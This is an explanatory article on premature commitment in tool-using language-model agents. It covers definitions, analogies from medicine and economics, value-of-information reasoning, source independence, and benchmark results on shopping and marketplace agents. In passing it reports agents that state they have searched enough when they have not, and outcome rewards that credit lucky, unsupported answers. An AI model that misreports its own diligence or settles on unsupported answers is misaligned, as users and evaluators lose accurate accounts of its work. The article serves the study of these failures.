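# Premature commitment in tool-using language-model agents: stopping after one query and failing to cross-check sources

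## What it means for an agent to commit too soon

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools such as a search engine, a database or a web browser. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it gives a final answer. In most systems the model decides when it has read enough. If it stops too early, it answers from incomplete evidence, usually as fluently as it would after a thorough search. Researchers call this failure premature commitment, premature stopping or premature closure, though they do not always use these terms in the same way. The failure is most harmful on tasks that require a comparison, where even a good source cannot settle the question alone.

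### The loop and the action that ends it

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard form. At each step the model writes a thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language that changes nothing outside the model. It then takes an action, such as a search, and the surrounding software returns the result, called an observation. All three are added to the context, the text the model uses to choose what to do next. In the paper's notation, the context at step *t* is the sequence of observations and actions so far, *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*), and a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*) gives the probability of each possible next action. The agent therefore has only what the model retains from training and what its earlier actions happened to return.

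For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. One returned the first five sentences of a named page, one found the next sentence containing a given string, and one, "finish", submitted an answer and ended the run. The model can choose "finish" at any step, including the first, and nothing in the basic loop tests whether the observations support the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues limited the agent to seven steps and fell back on a different method if it had not answered by then. The loop has no minimum number of steps unless someone adds one to the harness, the software that runs the tools and sets the step limit.

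A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed trajectories from search agents, which averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (word fragments). Roughly three quarters of that text came from tools. The study included only models that expose their intermediate reasoning. Hidden reasoning is less of an obstacle to identifying premature commitment, because the tool calls alone show which sources the agent consulted before it answered.

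Developers train many search agents, including *Search-R1* (2025), with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts it to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final answer. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes an exact-match version, in which a run scores 1 if its answer matches an accepted one, ignoring differences such as capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the agent read.

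### Two suppliers, one query

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent which of two suppliers, A or B, would charge less for an order, including delivery. The agent can query both suppliers' price systems. It queries A's, reads that the goods cost $480 and delivery $20, and answers "A" without querying B's.

The agent never retrieved B's price. Its answer is right if B's total is $530 and wrong if it is $470, but the trajectory is identical in both cases. An outcome reward would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

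This is premature commitment, which means settling on an answer while the agent could still obtain evidence that might change it. The evidence has to be obtainable. If B's system is down and no other source lists B's prices, an agent that answers "A" has given an unsupported answer, but it has not stopped early, because there was nothing left to read. The evidence also has to be capable of changing the answer. If the manager had asked whether A would fill the order for under $600, one query would have been enough and a second would have been wasteful. We therefore can't detect premature commitment by counting queries unless we also know what the task required. When an agent consults only one source for a task that needs more, as with the suppliers, the failure is called single-source stopping.

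### Wrong, lucky and consistent answers

A wrong answer is weak evidence of early stopping. The agent might query both suppliers and still get it wrong, because B's page lists last year's delivery charge or because the model makes an addition error. When Yao and colleagues sorted 50 failed ReAct runs by hand, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning (including runs stuck repeating the same action) and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. Another 29% were correct answers that did not match the reference wording.

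An agent can also commit too soon and still answer correctly. Yao and colleagues also examined 50 runs with correct answers and found made-up reasoning or facts in 6% of them, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons without tools. Fabrication is broader than early stopping, so these figures don't estimate how often agents skip a query and still answer correctly, but they do show that accuracy scores include some answers without proper support. Such answers could make up a large part of a score. In the supplier case, if A is cheaper in 80% of the orders in a test, an agent that never looks at B and always answers "A" scores 80%.

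An agent can be consistent across runs without being thorough. If it runs the supplier task ten times, it may query only A and answer "A" every time, without ever checking B's price. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), which mainly studies the model's internal states across repeated runs, reports 21 questions out of 94 on which an agent gave one answer in most of its runs and was nearly always wrong. Runs can also differ, with one starting with A and another with B, and each can still be thorough.

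### Rival uses of the term

Mehta and Datta place commitment earlier in the run, when an agent settles on one interpretation and follows it from then on. They call this "premature" only when it shuts out a useful revision. For example, an agent might read A's price, decide that A is the bargain, and then query B but dismiss its lower total as a temporary promotion. Counting sources would not reveal this error. It is also hard to detect by other means, and Mehta and Datta acknowledge that their experiments never directly observed an agent rejecting a correction.

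In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), agents shop in simulated online marketplaces, and the commitment is a purchase. "Premature commitment with unresolved evidence" means buying while a decisive fact is still missing, delayed, in conflict or misread. Often the agent has already found the best product but rejects it after confusing the list price with the price it would pay. In the supplier example, an agent would commit too soon if it saw $480 on A's page and $460 on B's and answered "B" without opening the page where B adds $50 for delivery. Li and colleagues use a separate term, premature search closure, for agents that stop looking after a few acceptable options. The distinction is useful in a shop with dozens of products, but it is less clear when the task names two options and the agent reads only about A, because B is then both an unexamined option and an unresolved price.

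Liang and colleagues had annotators give each failed run a single root cause, the earliest and most direct mechanism behind the failure. Premature stopping does not qualify, because their guidelines treat it, like ineffective queries, as a manifestation of some other mechanism. They tried finer labels in a pilot, but some became catch-alls because a wrong candidate could mean that the agent had settled on a partial match, accepted a violated condition or explained away contrary evidence. So they put premature commitment in a wider category, Candidate Mismanagement, for agents that mishandle the options they have found. If B turned out to be cheaper, the supplier run would instead fall under Search Coverage Gap, because B's price never entered the trajectory. If the agent's answer of A happened to be right, the run would not be in their collection, which contains only runs with wrong answers.

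Their objection is partly right, because "it stopped early" does not explain why the agent stopped. The model may have misread the question, relied on a remembered price for B, or learned in training to keep its runs short, and each cause needs a different fix. But someone evaluating an agent usually sees the behaviour well before they know its cause, and can describe it in the meantime.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, identifies premature commits by comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task. It labels the point where the runs diverge a premature commit if the failed run commits there and the successful one does something else. This method is easy to apply and doesn't require knowing why the agent committed, but it does require a successful run for comparison. It also misses cases where an agent commits too soon but happens to answer correctly,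 because those runs don't count as failures.

From here on, premature commitment has the meaning given with the supplier example. The term describes the evidence at the moment the agent answers, whether or not the answer is correct and whatever the cause. An agent that has read B's price and explained it away has a different fault. The word "might" in the definition matters because Mehta and Datta use a narrower test. They call settling premature when the agent has yet to gather or use evidence that *would* change its path, which excludes the supplier agent whenever B turns out to be more expensive. But the agent could not have known that when it answered, and the same habit may lead to a wrong answer on the next order.

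### Premature closure in medicine

An agent that commits too soon makes a mistake that doctors call premature closure. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) defined it as the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. The study examined 100 cases of diagnostic error, 33 of them fatal, and found that premature closure was the most common cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon. It also found nearly six contributing factors per case, so premature closure was seldom the only cause.

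Researchers still dispute whether premature closure explains an error or only labels it. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students written cases, some with a detail that pointed to the wrong disease. Accuracy was 27% without the detail, 17% when it came at the end and 11% when it came at the beginning. Students read significantly faster, by about 11% per word, only when the detail came early, which Al Essa and colleagues take as a direct sign of closure. They attribute the errors to the misleading information and regard closure as a consequence of misplaced confidence in a first idea. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, replies that the students may have been reasoning well, because the detail was one more clinical fact and a purely statistical program would also have shifted towards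 the wrong disease. That accounts for the errors but not for the faster reading, since the timing of the detail would not affect such a program. However, students had been told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, so the instructions may have caused some of the haste.

A missed item doesn't prove that a search stopped early, as research on radiologists illustrates. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image tend to miss others. Researchers in the 1960s named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that radiologists stopped looking after the first find. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of this literature, nobody tested the theory for about thirty years, and the first test found that radiologists spent just as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one. Later tests gave mixed results,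 though Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, report early termination among people looking for faint faces in photographs of natural scenes. With an agent, we can at least check the trajectory to see whether the search took place.

Medical researchers have since applied the term to language models, and its meaning has changed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use it for a model that answers when it would have been safer to ask for clarification, abstain, escalate or refuse. In one test, they removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions, and the models still picked one of the remaining options 55–81% of the time. The models failed to decline, but they had no further source to consult, so this failure falls outside the definition used here.

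Clinical agents that can order tests are much closer to the supplier case. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that could request information one item at a time but diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia at the first step. It never requested a blood count, which would have pointed to the patient's acute leukaemia. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) marks the point in each case where the evidence becomes sufficient for a diagnosis. Among the cases where a model submitted a wrong diagnosis before that point, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78%, depending on the model, once it saw the evidence up to the mark. In the rest, reading that evidence would not have been enough to put the correct diagnosis first.

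### Satisficing

Economics has a less critical term for stopping early: satisficing. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Herbert Simon used it to describe a decision maker who starts with an idea of what is good enough, called an aspiration, and searches until an alternative meets it. He contrasted this with the economist George Stigler's account, in which the searcher continues until the cost of looking further equals the expected return. Simon objected that Stigler's rule requires people to estimate those costs and returns in situations already too complicated for them. People do seem to satisfice, particularly in a hurry. *A simple satisficing model* cites an experiment in which participants under a time limit tended to take the first option that met their aspiration.

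Satisficing still works when the question sets a threshold. A manager who wants any supplier under $600 should stop at A's $500. But "which is cheaper?" sets no threshold, so the agent needs B's total as well as A's to answer it. Stigler's rule still applies to this question, and a rough estimate is enough in the supplier case, because the second query takes only one more tool call and skipping it risks placing the order with the more expensive supplier.

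## Deciding whether the evidence read so far settles the answer

An agent has sufficient evidence when nothing it could still read would change the correct answer. An evaluator can often check this without knowing the correct answer. The evaluator lists the facts the answer depends on, marks the ones the agent hasn't read, and tries each value an unread fact could take. If the correct answer stays the same every time, the agent can stop. If it changes, an answer given now is unsupported, even if it turns out to be right.

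### Trying every value

In the supplier task, the answer depends on the price of the goods and the delivery charge at both A and B. The agent has read A's two figures, which add up to $500, but neither of B's. B's total could still be above or below $500, so the agent can't stop yet. If it then reads that B charges $510 for the goods alone, it can answer "A" without reading B's delivery charge, because no delivery charge could bring B's total below $500. In a price comparison like this, the agent only needs to check the lowest and highest totals B could have, because if neither changes the answer, no total in between will.

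*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) formalizes this idea for problems made up of variables and constraints. A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values determines the value the question asks for. For example, if Janet ate one egg and we want to know how many she has left, the number she started with is sufficient. Leading models at the time picked the right missing fact in more than 80% of school mathematics problems but in less than half of logic and planning problems. They often failed to pick it even in problems they could solve when given all the facts.

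A missing fact matters only if it would change the answer, and some facts change the figures behind an answer without changing the answer itself. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built planning tasks in which a person knows facts missing from the agent's records, and used a solver to compute whether each fact changes the best plan. One task concerns a sweet factory whose records give an outdated price for glucose syrup. The correct price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend of sweets is the same at either price. An agent therefore needs the correct price to forecast the profit but not to choose the blend.

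Trying unread facts one at a time can miss a combination that changes the answer. Suppose A costs $500 and B costs $520, including a $15 delivery charge, and the agent hasn't checked whether B waives that charge or gives a $15 bulk discount. Either concession alone leaves B more expensive, at $505, but both together bring it down to $490. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in a task about scheduling shared rides, where a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself but changed the best plan when combined with the other hidden facts. The safe course is to try the unread facts in combination, but ten yes-or-no facts already have 1,024 combinations. For larger tasks, annotators can instead mark the evidence that an answer needs, and evaluators can score runs against those marks.

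Models are not very good at telling which missing facts matter. Tang and colleagues paired many of the decisive facts with look-alikes that didn't change the best plan, such as an early return time for a different vehicle. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the decisive facts and 32–41% of the look-alikes. The difference disappeared on most of the larger tasks. These agents were questioning a person simulated by a language model, who could send only 15 messages, so the result is more about choosing what to find out than about deciding when to stop. But an agent that can't tell which facts are decisive has no good basis for deciding that it has read enough.

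### An experiment that automates the test

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, turned the try-every-value test into a program and used it to count unsupported answers. Each task gave a model a small table of five candidates, a rule for who qualified, and one blank field that could affect the result. In half the tasks, a candidate qualified only if every required field was "yes". In the other half, a second revision of the data replaced the first, and one candidate's revised value was missing. The model had to name the only candidate who qualified or reply that the evidence did not establish one. The instructions defined a missing value as unknown, not false, gave the location of the blank field, and allowed one tool call to look it up.

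In one of these tables, Lucas had three "yes" values, while Emma had two and a blank. If the blank meant "no", only Lucas qualified and the correct answer was "Lucas". If it meant "yes", both qualified and the correct answer was "not established". Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the point that a "yes" for Emma would mean both qualified, but the model excluded her because it couldn't confirm the "yes", and it answered "Lucas" without making the tool call.

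Bronder's program filled the blank with each permitted value in turn and worked out the correct answer for each. If those answers differed and the model had still named a candidate, the program flagged the model's answer as unsupported. The program never used the hidden value. Bronder gave every table two hidden versions, one in which the only candidate that appeared to qualify was the right answer and one in which it wasn't. The visible data was the same in both, so the program treated a correct guess the same way as a wrong one.

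The main experiment ran 256 prompts twice each, with different random seeds, for 512 responses per model. Qwen3-32B called the tool in 469 of them and gave an unsupported answer in 33, or 6.4%. Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 and gave no unsupported answers. Qwen's 33 unsupported answers came from 31 prompts, 29 of which produced one in only one of their two runs. An evaluator who ran each prompt once would probably have missed nearly half of those 31 prompts.

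Bronder then continued each of the 33 failed runs from just after the answer in three ways. The program supplied a tool reply that showed the answer was wrong, one that supported it, or one that reached the right field but returned no value. The three replies differed by a single character, and Bronder varied which letter stood for which value to rule out that the model withdrew its answer whenever it saw a particular letter. Qwen withdrew all 33 answers when the evidence went against them and kept all 33 when the evidence supported them. It also kept all 33 after the empty reply, though they still had no support, so an extra turn alone was not enough to make it reconsider.

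A separate experiment with 64 tasks tested the program as an automatic checker, a simple case of a stopping rule that the harness enforces. Qwen gave unsupported answers in 21 tasks, 10 of them wrong and 11 correct by chance. The checker added one call for each unsupported answer. Once Qwen had the missing value, it corrected all 10 errors and kept the 11 correct answers, which the evidence now supported. This raised the number of correct answers from 54 to all 64. Before checking, Qwen gave unsupported answers in about a third of tasks, five times its rate in the larger experiment, so neither figure is a good guide to how often it does this in general.

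These results are strong, but the material is very easy. The tables are artificial, and each has a single blank with a known location and few possible values. The study covers two models running on one workstation, and its only author is an independent researcher who relied heavily on AI systems for analysis and drafting. Gemma ran with sampling settings chosen for Qwen. It was also never given a complete table, so it may call the tool whether or not it needs to. Every correction in the replays changed a named candidate to "not established", and Bronder did not test whether evidence would move an overcautious model the other way. The trial of the checker also did not measure how many needless calls it would make in ordinary use.

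### What another query is worth

Unless the question is as constrained as filling one blank in a table, an unread page could contain almost anything. B might be holding a clearance sale, or A's price page might be out of date. An agent that had to rule out every possibility could never stop. In practice, the evidence is sufficient when no unread source is likely enough to change the answer to justify another query. Judging that requires rough probabilities and an estimate of the time and compute each query would take.

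Suppose A's total for a smaller order is $104, and B's is equally likely to be anything from $90 to $130. B would cost $110 on average, so "A" is the better answer if the agent has to choose without looking. That answer is wrong whenever B costs less than $104, which is 35% of cases ($14 of the $40 range), and B is then cheaper by $7 on average. Reading B's total therefore saves an average of 0.35 × $7 = $2.45, and the query is worth making if it costs less than that. This justifies a tool call that costs a cent but not a phone call that takes $5 of someone's time.

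The value of the query depends heavily on what the agent has already read about A:

| A's total | Better answer without reading B | Chance that it is wrong | Average saving from reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88 | A | 0% | $0 |
| $92 | A | 5% | $0.05 |
| $104 | A | 35% | $2.45 |
| $110 | Either | 50% | $5.00 |
| $120 | B | 25% | $1.25 |

The second query is worth most when the two suppliers look evenly matched, and nothing when A's price is below any price B could charge. It is also worth more when a wrong choice costs more. If a wrong choice also means cancelling and reordering at a cost of $50, the value of the query when A's price is $104 rises by 0.35 × $50, to $19.95.

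Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general form of this calculation to agents that can ask their users questions. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected value of the best action under the agent's current beliefs *b*. A question *q* may receive various answers *y*, each of which would lead to new beliefs *b<sub>y</sub>*. The value of the question is

VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y* | *q*, *b*) *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*).

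The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each question. It asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive net value. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

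The calculation needs benefits and costs in the same unit. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a legal search where reading a document costs £5 of an analyst's time and finding a relevant one avoids £200 of litigation. It also points out that if learning the whole truth would be worth less than the cost of the next look, stopping is certainly right, without any need to estimate what that look would reveal.

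Estimating the probabilities is harder than doing the arithmetic with them. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a game with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could name a box at any time or check one first, but each check reduced the prize. When the prompt stated the probability for each box, the model followed the reference strategy in 94% of games, compared with 23% when it didn't. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since nobody can play well without the probabilities, but it suggests that the model could weigh a check against the reduction in the prize once it had them. On a set of factual questions, however, the model's own stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A correction that Ding and colleagues fitted to earlier questions cut the difference to about 3 points.

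How much an agent has read is a poor substitute for this kind of estimate, because more material can make a model more willing to answer even when it doesn't settle the question. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave 12 models questions whose answers nobody could know in advance, so the right response was to decline. From the lightest to the heaviest level of supplied evidence, the average share of questions the models answered anyway rose from 9% to 35% on cryptocurrency, 4% to 37% on sport and 9% to 56% on weather. At the heaviest level, some models never answered and others always did.

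### Why independence matters more than the number of sources

In the cases discussed so far, the unread source covered something new, such as B's price. An agent may also consult a second source to check a fact it has already read, in case the first source is wrong. How much this cross-checking helps depends on whether the second source could contain a different mistake.

Suppose an agent looks up B's delivery charge on two websites, each of which is right 90% of the time. If the sites are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their wrong figures match one time in ten, they agree on a wrong figure in 0.1% of cases. So when they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.81 / 0.811, or about 99.9%. If the second site copied its figure from the first, they agree whether the figure is right or wrong, and the probability stays at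 90% however many more copies the agent finds.

Even a modest suspicion of copying makes agreement between two sites weaker evidence. If there is a one-in-five chance that the second site copied the first, their agreement makes the answer about 97.5% likely to be correct. The risk of error is then about twenty times what it would be if the sites were known to be independent.

Agreement also means little if neither source is credible. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses the philosopher C. I. Lewis's argument that agreement between witnesses supports a claim only if each witness has some credibility of their own. Suppose the delivery example has one right figure and ten wrong ones. A site that picks among them at random is right one time in eleven, and when two such sites agree, they are still right only one time in eleven.

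An independent source is useful because it can contradict the first source. The two websites in the example would give different figures 19% of the time, and the agent would then know that at least one of them is wrong. A copy can only repeat what the agent has already read, so querying it is pointless by the try-every-value test.

Disagreement helps only if the agent can act on it. If two sites are each right 90% of the time, each has about a 48% chance of being right when they disagree. An agent that must then pick one will still be right 90% of the time overall, the same as if it had read one site. If it can consult a third independent site whenever the first two disagree, its accuracy rises to about 98%, with an average of 2.2 queries. A rule that considers only the next query's benefit can miss this gain. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) points out that several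 tests can be useful together even when none of them looks worth running alone.

Readers often can't tell from the text whether sources are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for a simple case with two reports on a yes-or-no question, each right 70% of the time. If both say yes, the probability of yes is about 84.5% if they are independent and 70% if one is a copy. The reports look identical either way, so no rule that uses only the reports can give the right probability in both cases. Comparing wording doesn't solve this, because two people can describe separate observations in the same words and a copy can be a thorough paraphrase. In an experiment with language-model reports, Bara tested a method that grouped reports by similarity. Rewording the reports changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of original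 sources changed it by only 0.04.

Copied sources can make an agent badly overconfident. Bara had a small language model read invented company memos and estimate revenue, then combined the estimates as if they were independent. The combined 95% intervals contained the true figure 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Rereading a source can catch some slips, so partly dependent reports are worth more than one report but less than the same number of independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, then in the simplest model *m* reports carry as much information as *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent ones. In Bara's estimates, ρ was about 0.8 because the reports shared both a memo and a model that tended to repeat its mistakes, so 32 reports were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

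Copied evidence is also common in ordinary search results. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a correctness check. Of these, 85 (33%) cited several pages that did not trace back to at least two independent origins. In another 32, the assistant had found conflicting evidence but didn't acknowledge it. The audit covers a single service, but it shows that a correct answer with several citations doesn't prove that the agent cross-checked anything.

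A model's own memory may not be an independent source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models and found that a model accepts a wrong value from outside more readily if it already considered that value likely. In their example, a calculator returns 137 instead of 127 for 4 × 28 + 15. If the model might have made the same mistake on its own, the calculator seems to confirm the wrong answer.

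### When one source is enough

The BBC's *Breaking News*, a guidance note for its news website, sets a general aim of two independent sources before running a story but allows exceptions. Staff can rely on the Associated Press alone for a Pentagon statement, for instance, because the agency's report only has to establish what the Pentagon said, not whether it was true. For some stories the UK desk may also rely on the Press Association alone, but it treats details such as a death toll with caution until it has confirmed them. An older chapter of the BBC's editorial guidelines, *Section 03 Accuracy*, asks staff to prefer first-hand sources and to be reluctant to rely on a single source.

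The clearest case for stopping after one lookup is when the source is an authoritative record. If the manager asks what A charges for delivery, A's own ordering system settles the answer, and a comparison site that gives another figure is probably out of date. Suppose the ordering system is right 99.9% of the time and the comparison site 90%. If they disagree, the ordering system still has about a 99% chance of being right, so checking the comparison site wouldn't change the answer. But a record is authoritative only about certain facts, and A's system can't establish whether B is cheaper.

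One source can also be enough when little depends on the answer. If the manager only wants a rough idea of delivery charges before asking for quotes, a figure that is right 90% of the time may do, because the quotes will correct any mistake. The same 10% risk may easily justify another query if the agent is about to place a large order that no one can cancel. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the answer was for before judging whether the agent stopped too soon.

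## How agents fail on tasks that require comparison

An agent comparing options can fail because it never reads about the best one, or because it reads about it and still chooses another. Both errors can produce the same final answer, so a test has to record what the agent read as well as what it chose. Forcing another query may help in the first case, but it does little when the agent has already seen the evidence and misjudged it.

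### Building a test that exposes the failure

A good test needs a task with a single best answer, an early answer that looks acceptable but is wrong, and a matched control. The control is a second version of the task that differs only in the factor under study. Suppose a purchasing manager wants the cheapest supplier under $600. Supplier A charges $500 in total and Supplier B charges $470, but the supplier directory lists A first with a "recommended" badge. An agent that stops at A gives the wrong answer, even though A is within budget, because B is cheaper.

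In the control, the directory lists the same suppliers at the same prices, but in random order and without the badge. If an agent usually picks B in the control and A in the test, it can do the comparison, and the ordering or the badge is causing the error. If it usually picks A in both, it may just be bad at adding delivery charges.

The early answer has to be wrong, because otherwise an agent that never looked at B would get full marks. There also has to be only one best answer. If B were cheaper but slower and the manager hadn't said which mattered more, neither choice would be a clear mistake. The agent must also be able to reach B's price in both versions with steps to spare, because otherwise stopping at A would not be its own decision.

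Even then, the score alone doesn't show why an agent failed. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines tests that inject errors into agents' tools, points out that two runs can contain the same error and end the same way even though only one agent came across evidence contradicting it. In the supplier test, the evaluator would check whether the agent opened B's page before answering.

### Shopping when the marketplace favours certain products

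CAVEAT, the shopping benchmark from Li and colleagues, follows this design closely. It has nine simulated marketplaces, covering general retail, short-term lodging, food delivery and other trades, and 52 tasks with about 70 products each. A request sets thresholds, such as "a laptop under $1,000", and states preferences, such as "the cheapest". Exactly one product meets every threshold and is also best on every preference. The catalogue includes near misses, such as a cheaper laptop that fails one requirement.

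Each task has a control version and a steered version. The steered version uses eight practices common in online retail to promote six products, chosen at random from those that are not the best answer. The products, prices and other facts are the same in both versions, and the agent can find all of them before it buys.

Li and colleagues ran five models three times on the control and steered versions of every task, for 780 runs per version. The agents bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning effort, held up best but still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Purchases of the six promoted products rose from 1.3% of control runs to 62.8% of steered runs, so they made up most of the errors in the steered runs.

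To find out which practices mattered, Li and colleagues turned them on one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 20 general-retail tasks, with 60 runs for each condition:

| Practice in use | Runs that bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 60 of 60 |
| Sponsored slots near the top of the results | 38 |
| A default ranking that favours promoted products | 45 |
| Showing part of the price late | 50 |
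| Preselected add-ons and bundles | 54 |
| Discount badges and reference prices | 56 |
| Extra steps for some choices | 57 |
| Trust badges and prominent ratings | 58 |
| Low-stock and popularity messages | 59 |
| All eight together | 31 |

Practices that control what the agent sees first did the most damage, followed by showing a price late. Low-stock messages and trust badges made almost no difference on their own, and with 60 runs, a gap of one or two could easily be due to chance.

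A further experiment moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents visited its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they visited the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. The 15 extra visits can't account for all 48 purchases, so agents must also have judged the product more favourably or stopped before they found a better one.

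The clearest example of an agent failing to look further comes from five larger tasks, each with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, now at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of control runs. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped on the first page with a product that met the thresholds but wasn't the best. It could have turned the page or filtered or sorted the results, and no run reached the 250-step limit.

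Li and colleagues kept the best product off the first page of the default order, so in the 90% of control runs that succeeded, the agent must have turned pages, filtered or sorted. The result therefore doesn't show that stopping on the first page works when the ordering is neutral. Sorting can justify stopping early. If the user wants the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements and the agent sorts by price, it can stop at the first laptop that meets them all, because no later one will be cheaper. In the marketplace's own order, a cheaper match could still appear further down.

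In the delayed-price test, search results showed the price of a basic configuration, and only the product page showed the price of the configuration the user wanted. GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable model in the same family, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time the one with the delayed price. These failures are harder to classify because the agent may have failed to look up the full price, or seen it and not gone back to compare.

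In 23 other runs, the agent found the best product but then ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged a deciding fact. These runs covered 19 combinations of model, task and version, and in 13 of those combinations another run got the fact right and succeeded.

Agents also invented priorities that the user hadn't stated. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol requests with two unranked preferences, such as light weight and long battery life, and then swapped their order. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It therefore misread what the user wanted, and it also searched too little, because it never reached the overall best product.

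More reasoning helped considerably on the general-retail tasks. With all eight practices on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3%. High effort did not help GPT-5.6 Sol on the steered 88-page tasks. It could search further on those tasks, since it reached 80% after Li and colleagues changed the harness.

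An agent's statement that it has searched enough is weak evidence that it has. Li and colleagues read 200 trajectories and found such statements often in both successful and failed runs.

These rates don't estimate how often agents fail on real shopping sites. In every task the marketplace promotes something other than the best product, and the main experiment uses all eight practices at once. Real sites sometimes promote the best product, and they may also contain fake reviews and other false claims, which CAVEAT leaves out.

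### Accepting the first offer

Some agents accept the first offer they receive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which a customer's agent messages restaurants or contractors, and they reply with offers. After the first offer arrives, the agent can pay for it or check for others.

Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate when hiring contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

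Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents weren't really comparing offers. Agents that collected all three offers and then favoured the earliest would produce the same percentages, but another of their tests makes that explanation less likely. When several businesses were listed together in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for the one at the top. The preference for the first offer appeared when offers arrived one after another, which suggests that the agents mostly didn't wait to look at the others.

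How much the customer loses depends on how much the offers differ. In a market with 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues measured the value customers received minus what they paid, and varied how many search results each agent saw. Going from three results to a hundred cut this measure by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its purchases were no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents that contact more businesses receive more poor offers early and then accept one of them.

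All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may look at more options before choosing. Taking the first offer also complicates other research on agents as buyers, because the choices of an agent that does this don't show whether it prefers low prices. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, therefore tries to measure a model's preferences only after the model has overcome the first-offer effect.

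### Using every query and still missing the best answer

Making agents use more queries would not fix every case. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a fixed number of queries, usually 36 or 48, and every run used all of them. The score was the best result the model found at any point, so a model could lose points only by querying in the wrong places, not by stopping early.

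Each of the three tasks had an easy early trap:

- In the first, the model looked for the highest point on a hidden curve by asking for its height at positions of its choice. The curve had seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak that reached 20.
- In the second, it explored a branching tree. Some branches paid well at first and then levelled off, while others started low and rose steadily.
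- In the third, it set 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of the conditions were copies of a single one involving four variables, so a model that improved its score bit by bit could miss two thirds of the points.

In a failed run on the curve, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, spread its first six queries across the range and then made the other 42 around the low peaks. On the tree, the same model followed a branch to its end no matter how small the reward. On the third task, it changed only a few variables at a time.

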